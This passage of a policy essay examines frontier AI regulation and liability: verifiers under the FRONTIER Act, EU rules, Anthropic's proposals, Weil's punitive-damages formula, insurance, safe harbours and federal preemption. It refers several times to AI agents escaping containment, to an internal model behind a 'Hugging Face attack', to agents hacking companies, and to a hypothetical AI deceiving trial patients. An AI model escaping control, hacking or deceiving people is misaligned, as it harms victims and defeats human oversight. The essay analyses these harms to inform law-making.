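The European Union is trying to build its own expertise. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. In the United States, the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported. The FRONTIER Act itself doesn't include that money. A developer that only just counts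 as very large spends at least 33 times that amount on AI over the same period. Checking a model costs much less than building one, so the funding gap doesn't make testing hopeless, but the centre would have to compete for the same engineers.

The act relies on private verifiers instead. A verifier can pay higher salaries than the government, and it must have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if models it has passed turn out not to be safe enough. But the developer still chooses its verifier, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The act also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures somebody. This immunity may persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it also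 weakens their incentive to do the work well.

### Rules that arrive late

The EU's AI Act shows how slow advance regulation can be. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were mostly due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

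This is good evidence that governments struggle to get detailed rules ready on time. It is weaker evidence about rules for frontier developers, because the postponed duties cover how people use AI, and the Commission's powers over the models themselves took effect on schedule.

The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, would have a similar problem. It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and very large developers then have a year from the first licence to hire one. If everybody used the full time allowed, the first assessments would start at least a year and a half after the bill became law. If the length of task that AI can do kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold in that time. But the bill's emergency powers would apply from the first day, so it wouldn't depend entirely on these assessments.

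Approval also delays products. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after it accepts the application. After a review that long, a frontier model could be several months behind foreign rivals that didn't need approval. A legislature could shorten the delay by letting a model go on sale after, say, 30 days unless the agency objects, but an overworked agency would then approve models by default.

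### Models that never reach the market

Rules that apply only at release don't cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Act partly has this gap, since it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

The FRONTIER Act avoids much of the problem. Its verifiers must consider how companies use models internally, and the Secretary of Commerce can suspend an unreleased model. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam also pushed to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). That would be useful, because a report every six months is a poor way to catch escaping agents in time, and the secretary can't stop an escape that nobody has noticed. A containment rule could require isolated test computers and someone to respond to alerts, whether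 or not the company plans to sell the model.

### Proposals from the companies to be regulated

Large companies sometimes want regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more. A team of 50 people to deal with regulators is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a start-up. The agency may also come to depend on the companies for information and future jobs, and start to adopt their views. Experience with drug approval suggests that these problems are hard to avoid altogether, because the system is easier to run with few companies and the cost of approval helps keep the number small.

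The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that their bill puts the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. Representative Scott Franklin said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. This answers most of the worry about start-ups, but not the worry that some dangerous developers will be too small for the heaviest duties to apply.

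Anthropic's proposals are harder to judge. In June 2026 it said that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) reported that the company wanted the government to have "the legal authority to block or deter" the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic is unusual in asking for a law that could take its own main product off the market.

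However, Anthropic's draft is easier on Anthropic than the FRONTIER Act would be. Under the draft, the government would need a judge's permission to stop a model, so the Commerce Department could no longer suspend a dangerous model on its own authority. That would probably prevent a repeat of the June order. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

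Anthropic's proposal would require outside evaluation of more companies than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. The framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier only for companies that average well over $1 billion in revenue and $3 billion in spending each year. Anthropic's proposal would therefore apply to some rivals that wouldn't need a verifier under the House bill, which probably both closes a loophole and burdens competitors.

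Anthropic may also have delayed a rival bill on advanced AI that would regulate the company. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to unnamed sources cited by the news outlet Punchbowl and reported in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. The dispute was reportedly over giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

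## Changing liability law and combining the instruments

A power to stop a model works only as well as the official or judge using it can recognise the danger. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, doubts that government agencies know enough to do this well. Weil (2024) argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* for reforming liability law instead, so that developers have to work out the precautions themselves. He was answering van der Merwe and colleagues, who thought lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

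### Paying without being at fault

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to a pet tiger to explain why he wants strict liability for it. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, its owner has to compensate the neighbour however good the cage was.

Weil's main complaint about negligence law, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), is that courts ask a narrow question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, checking whether they used well-established safety techniques but not whether they should have built the model at all. Under strict liability, developers have a financial reason to consider whether to build it. They also have a reason to invent new safety techniques, because even a careful company saves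 money by having fewer accidents.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where a user gives a model a harmless goal and the model commits a wrong to reach it. The victim would have to show that the model did something a human could be sued for, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay. Some wrongs depend on a state of mind, so courts would presume that the model had whatever state of mind they would infer in a human who did the same thing. The bill would close a gap, but a developer would have to pay even if it had taken every known precaution.

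The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. The group argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence. That is true, but strict liability helps least in catastrophes, because a developer that can't afford the damages can't pay them under negligence or strict liability.

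### Charging for disasters that didn't happen

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by collecting the money earlier, in smaller cases. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to a victim's compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Under Weil's proposal, if a model did modest harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for that risk as well as compensation for the harm.

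Suppose a developer's models have a 0.05% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster that nobody could pay for. The expected uninsurable harm is $500 million. If the developer also expects five smaller accidents from the same kind of failure, it would owe $100 million in punitive damages for each one, on top of the victim's compensation.

Weil's own method is more complicated. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives this formula for the punitive damages in one plaintiff's case:

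S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected uninsurable harm, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model.
- CP is this plaintiff's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how closely the uninsurable risk is tied to this kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
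- EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable injuries.

The equal split of $100 million is therefore correct only if the five victims suffered equal harm and their injuries are equally closely tied to the catastrophe. Suppose one case is an escape from a test environment, with an EP of 1, and the other four involve bad medical advice, with an EP of 0.25. The average EP is 0.4, so the developer would pay $250 million for the escape and $62.5 million for each of the others. N also applies to a single decision to train or release a model, so an annual figure of $500 million fits the formula only if the developer makes one such decision a year.

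If it worked, this would change the calculation for a developer worth $50 billion that won't spend $200 million a year to halve a 0.1% annual chance of a $1 trillion accident. The expected harm from that risk is about $1 billion a year. If the developer had to pay that amount through smaller cases, the precaution would save it about $500 million a year in damages, which is more than the precaution costs, so the developer would take it.

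However, this depends on smaller cases happening. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but says that in practice a jury would estimate how much harm the model had actually done. The difference hardly matters if five cases are nearly certain. But suppose there is only a 10% chance of a single small case. If the jury then awards $500 million, the developer's expected payment is $50 million. For the expected payment to reach $500 million, the jury would have to award $5 billion over one small accident.

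### Obstacles to Weil's plan

In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 patients into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm. Divided among the patients, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensatory damages.

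An American court would probably strike that award down. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. At nine times the compensation, the 100 patients would share $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion. The court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, who would include almost everyone a catastrophe would kill.

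Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. In 1993, for example, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But the Court later explained that it meant potential harm to the plaintiff, not to strangers.

Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's 2024 summary of his proposal, acknowledges that no court has based them on a disaster that didn't occur. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. A legislature could remove the malice requirement, but not the constitutional limits. It might avoid those limits by charging developers a fee for each near miss and keeping the money, but an agency would then probably have to estimate the risk, which Weil doesn't want agencies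 to do.

Estimating N is hard for anyone. Weil points out that regulators also have to estimate the risk to decide how strict to be, and they have to do it before the model has failed. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) asked whether juries could manage the calculation. Weil said they only have to be roughly right on average, because what matters is what companies expect to pay. This is a good answer if the errors cancel out, but I doubt they would, since each side would hire the experts whose estimates it liked.

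Weil also claims that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. This is true of compensation, because the jury only has to assess the harm that occurred, but not of his punitive damages, because the jury has to estimate the very probability that people disagree about.

The objection Weil takes most seriously is that catastrophes may come without warning shots, or that developers may expect them to. A company facing the threat of huge awards could even eliminate the small accidents without reducing the large risk. The formula is meant to discourage this by giving most weight to injuries closely tied to the catastrophe, but it produces no damages if there are no injuries. Weil also concedes that foreign developers may be out of reach, and that courts can't compensate for election disinformation or for harm that follows when one company's published model helps rivals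 speed up.

The Hugging Face attack was almost an ideal case for his plan, since the damage was limited and the same agents might have done much worse. But Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue, and courts can't award punitive damages without a plaintiff. The prospect of a $100 million award might have changed the company's mind.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or release a powerful model, with more coverage for more dangerous abilities. A developer couldn't release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's investors set aside enough money. Because this requirement applies before any harm occurs, it is a form of approval in which an insurer with its own money at stake decides.

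To price a $10 billion policy, an insurer has to estimate the chance of paying out. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the expected cost is $10 million a year, and the insurer adds something for expenses and profit. To make the estimate, the insurer would want to see test results, records of past incidents and proof that test computers are isolated, and would probably ask who answers alerts at night. If better monitoring halved the risk, the premium could fall by about $5 million.

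Insurance can also make a company careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of insurers that reduced harm and insurers that didn't. Those that reduced harm inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others underpriced their cover to win business, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages.

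He expects this to happen most often with catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders, who can't punish a careless company by taking their business elsewhere. Frontier AI fits this description well. But Trout doesn't think the market will produce the right insurance on its own. He favours a law requiring cover for catastrophes rather than routine losses, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. The law would bar developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the same owners would still bear the loss. Trout has an interest in this conclusion because he works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

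The larger problem is that insurers can run out of money too. Weil told Filan that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. With its liability capped at that amount, an insurer would save only $5 million a year in expected payouts by halving a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion accident, so it has no more reason than the developer to insist on a $200 million precaution. Compulsory insurance would therefore be most useful for dangerous developers with few assets, and for accidents of up to about $10 billion.

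Many insurers would rather not cover AI. One mistake in a popular model could injure thousands of customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. An exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the AI. If no insurer sold the required policy, a strict insurance requirement could unintentionally stop releases.

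The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers a way around this for American nuclear power. Reactor owners buy private insurance and share further losses among themselves, up to a fixed limit on their liability. Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI, since the public would bear the largest losses and developers would have less reason to prevent them. He is right, but the shared pool gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety, and that part might be worth copying without the limit.

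### Laws that protect developers from suits

Other proposals would reduce liability for developers that accept outside oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards. A developer that chose to join one and submit to yearly audits would get a **safe harbour**, protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. If a private body did its job badly, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection.

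Ball compares AI to the telephone, since nobody can sue the phone company when a swindler uses its lines. The comparison suits a model that answers ordinary questions better than it suits one that writes a working computer worm on request. His proposal would leave developers liable when their own models escape, so it wouldn't have protected OpenAI from a suit over Hugging Face. But it might well block the claims of people shot by a ChatGPT user, if OpenAI had been certified. Its main weakness is that several private bodies would compete for developers' business, so each would be tempted to set an easy standard. The threat of losing their licences is meant to prevent that, but it would work only if the commission was willing to remove protection from several major companies at once.

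The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would require less of developers in return for immunity. A developer would be immune when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used its product to serve a client, provided the developer had published documents about how the model works, what it is for and where it fails. A patient could still sue the doctor. This makes some sense, because a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses is well placed to catch its mistakes. But the developer would get immunity for describing faults that it may be much better able than the doctor to fix.

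### Laws that make developers easier to sue

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Its new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. This settles for the EU whether AI counts as a product, which OpenAI is disputing in American courts. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult.

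The directive is a big help to an injured chatbot user but does little about the dangers that most worry people in the field. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face can't. The directive also doesn't cover an internal research model, because it isn't on the market. In countries that keep the defence, a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A frontier developer might often be able to argue this.

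US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that it would classify AI systems as products under federal law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, victims, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue. A business that uses an AI system might have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That protects victims, but a small clinic could have to pay for a foreign developer's mistake.

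The bill would also strike out contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This matters because one big provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee says the bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law. That would help existing victims but can't deter conduct that has already happened. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that Congress would be basing a national system on lawsuits in which no court had yet found a chatbot company liable, but legislators can decide who should pay without waiting for a verdict.

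Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 borrows much of this and goes further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would cover financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and repeal Section 230 after two years. A shop that lost a week's trade because an AI agent crashed its bank's systems could then have a claim. An enormous number of claims would be possible, and a developer would struggle to predict how much it would owe.

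Most of the proposals from autumn 2026 are responses to escaped agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it had reason to know that its agent could hack but did not take reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that somebody intended the break-in. A separate rule would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes damage, and courts would have to decide what counts as recklessness in software.

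Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue when agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, 7 October, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

| Measure | Who gains protection | What is given up |
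|---|---|---|
| Ball's safe harbour | Certified developers | Victims' claims over misuse by customers |
| RISE Act | Developers whose tools professionals use | Clients' claims against the developer |
| EU directive | Injured individuals | Software companies' argument that they don't sell a product |
| AI LEAD Act | People and businesses harmed by AI | Contract waivers; some protection for businesses that use AI |
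| Blackburn's draft | The same, plus people with purely financial losses | Section 230; predictable costs for developers |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Victims of hacking by agents | The defence that nobody intended the break-in |
| CLAIM Act | Outsiders harmed by agents | Some of developers' present protection from their suits |

None of the American measures appears to have become law. Democrats plan new bills on company liability after they take control of Congress in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters.

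### Why a modest rule can make lawsuits work better

Governments often use safety rules and liability together, though economists had usually treated them as alternatives. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, by Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990), argues that the reason is companies' uncertainty about how much care a court will expect. If that uncertainty is small, companies may take too much care under negligence law, to be on the safe side. If it is large, they may take too little, because they may escape liability even when they are careless. A safety rule can correct for too little care. The paper also finds that a government using both should require less care in the rule than if it used the rule alone.

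For example, suppose a developer's agents might break into another company and do $100 million of damage. The developer can leave alerts unwatched, hire a day shift to watch them, or have them watched around the clock. Because courts are unpredictable, the chance that the developer has to pay after a break-in falls as it takes more care but never reaches 0% or 100%.

| Monitoring | Yearly cost | Chance of a break-in | Chance it has to pay | Developer's expected cost | Total cost to society |
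|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | 35% | $1.75 million | $5 million |
| Day shift | $1 million | 3.8% | 34% | $2.29 million | $4.8 million |
| Around the clock | $2 million | 1% | 15% | $2.15 million | $3 million |

With lawsuits alone, the developer does nothing, because that is cheapest for it. If a law requires only a day shift to watch alerts, the developer adds a night shift voluntarily, because the night shift costs $1 million and reduces its expected damages by more than that. The government gets the best result without having to know that the night shift was worthwhile.

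Rules can also make lawsuits easier to bring and win. Victims can use required records of what AI agents did as evidence, and can learn from required incident reports whom to sue. In many states, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence, so the plaintiff doesn't have to win a dispute between experts over what a careful developer would have done.

None of this would help with an accident so large that the developer can't pay the damages. The threat of damages then gives the developer little reason to take more precautions than the rule requires, so the rule itself has to require nearly all the precautions needed.

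### When obeying the rule becomes a defence

The same example shows how easily a rule can undermine lawsuits. Suppose the law bars lawsuits against any developer that has a day shift. The developer would then pay $1 million a year for a day shift or $2 million to watch around the clock, so it chooses the day shift. Society's cost rises from $3 million to $4.8 million. The low standard was useful only because a developer that met it could still be held liable.

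American courts usually avoid this by treating compliance with a regulation as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. Legislatures sometimes give compliance more weight. From 1996 Michigan barred most lawsuits over drugs that the FDA had approved. The law was an obstacle for Michigan residents seeking a share of a $4.85 billion settlement over the painkiller Vioxx, which was open to patients in other states. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

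A compliance defence is easier to justify when the standard is demanding and an independent party checks that the company meets it. Attaching one to a law like SB 53 would be a very bad idea, because a developer could write a modest promise, keep it, and be protected from lawsuits by the people it injured. The RISE Act comes fairly close to this mistake, because it grants immunity mainly in return for publishing documents.

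### Federal override

Congress can weaken lawsuits more broadly through a **federal override**, which displaces state law. Most American injury law is state law made by judges, so an override's effect depends heavily on whether it covers judge-made law. For products regulated by the FDA, the answer has depended on the statute's wording. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval blocked a patient's state-law claims over a burst heart catheter, because Congress had overridden state "requirements" for medical devices. A year later it let a musician who had lost her arm sue a drug company, because Congress had included no such clause for prescription drugs.

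Weil therefore wants any new AI rules to include a savings clause, a sentence stating that they don't displace injury claims. Ball disagrees with him about how much developers should pay but agrees on this point. His draft statute would set uniform national rules for developers while keeping the states' common law, consumer protection and criminal law.

The House draft of June 2026 takes a similar approach. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build models, but it would leave general laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights in place, as Saxena reported. The blocked laws would include California's requirement that developers summarise their training data. According to Broadband Breakfast, the freeze would expire together with the draft's federal transparency and audit duties, so states would not remain blocked after the federal rules lapsed.

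That is a much better bargain than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 and the Senate removed. The moratorium came with no federal safety rules for frontier developers, and Weil warned that it would leave a vacuum. An override can also replace strong rules with weaker ones. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* that Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws, including California's, although the company had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Whether the draft is strong enough depends on how one weighs testing, outside evaluation and a court-approved stop power against what California could do by itself. Trahan's plan to override only weaker state laws avoids that comparison, but developers could then face different rules in different states.

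The White House has taken conflicting positions on AI liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that it wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts say American law may not cover rogue agents. But in March its legislative framework had recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. The framework also urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability, as The Fulcrum notes. If Congress followed that advice without replacing the liability it removed, the families of the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge victims could lose the lawsuits the administration says it relies on.
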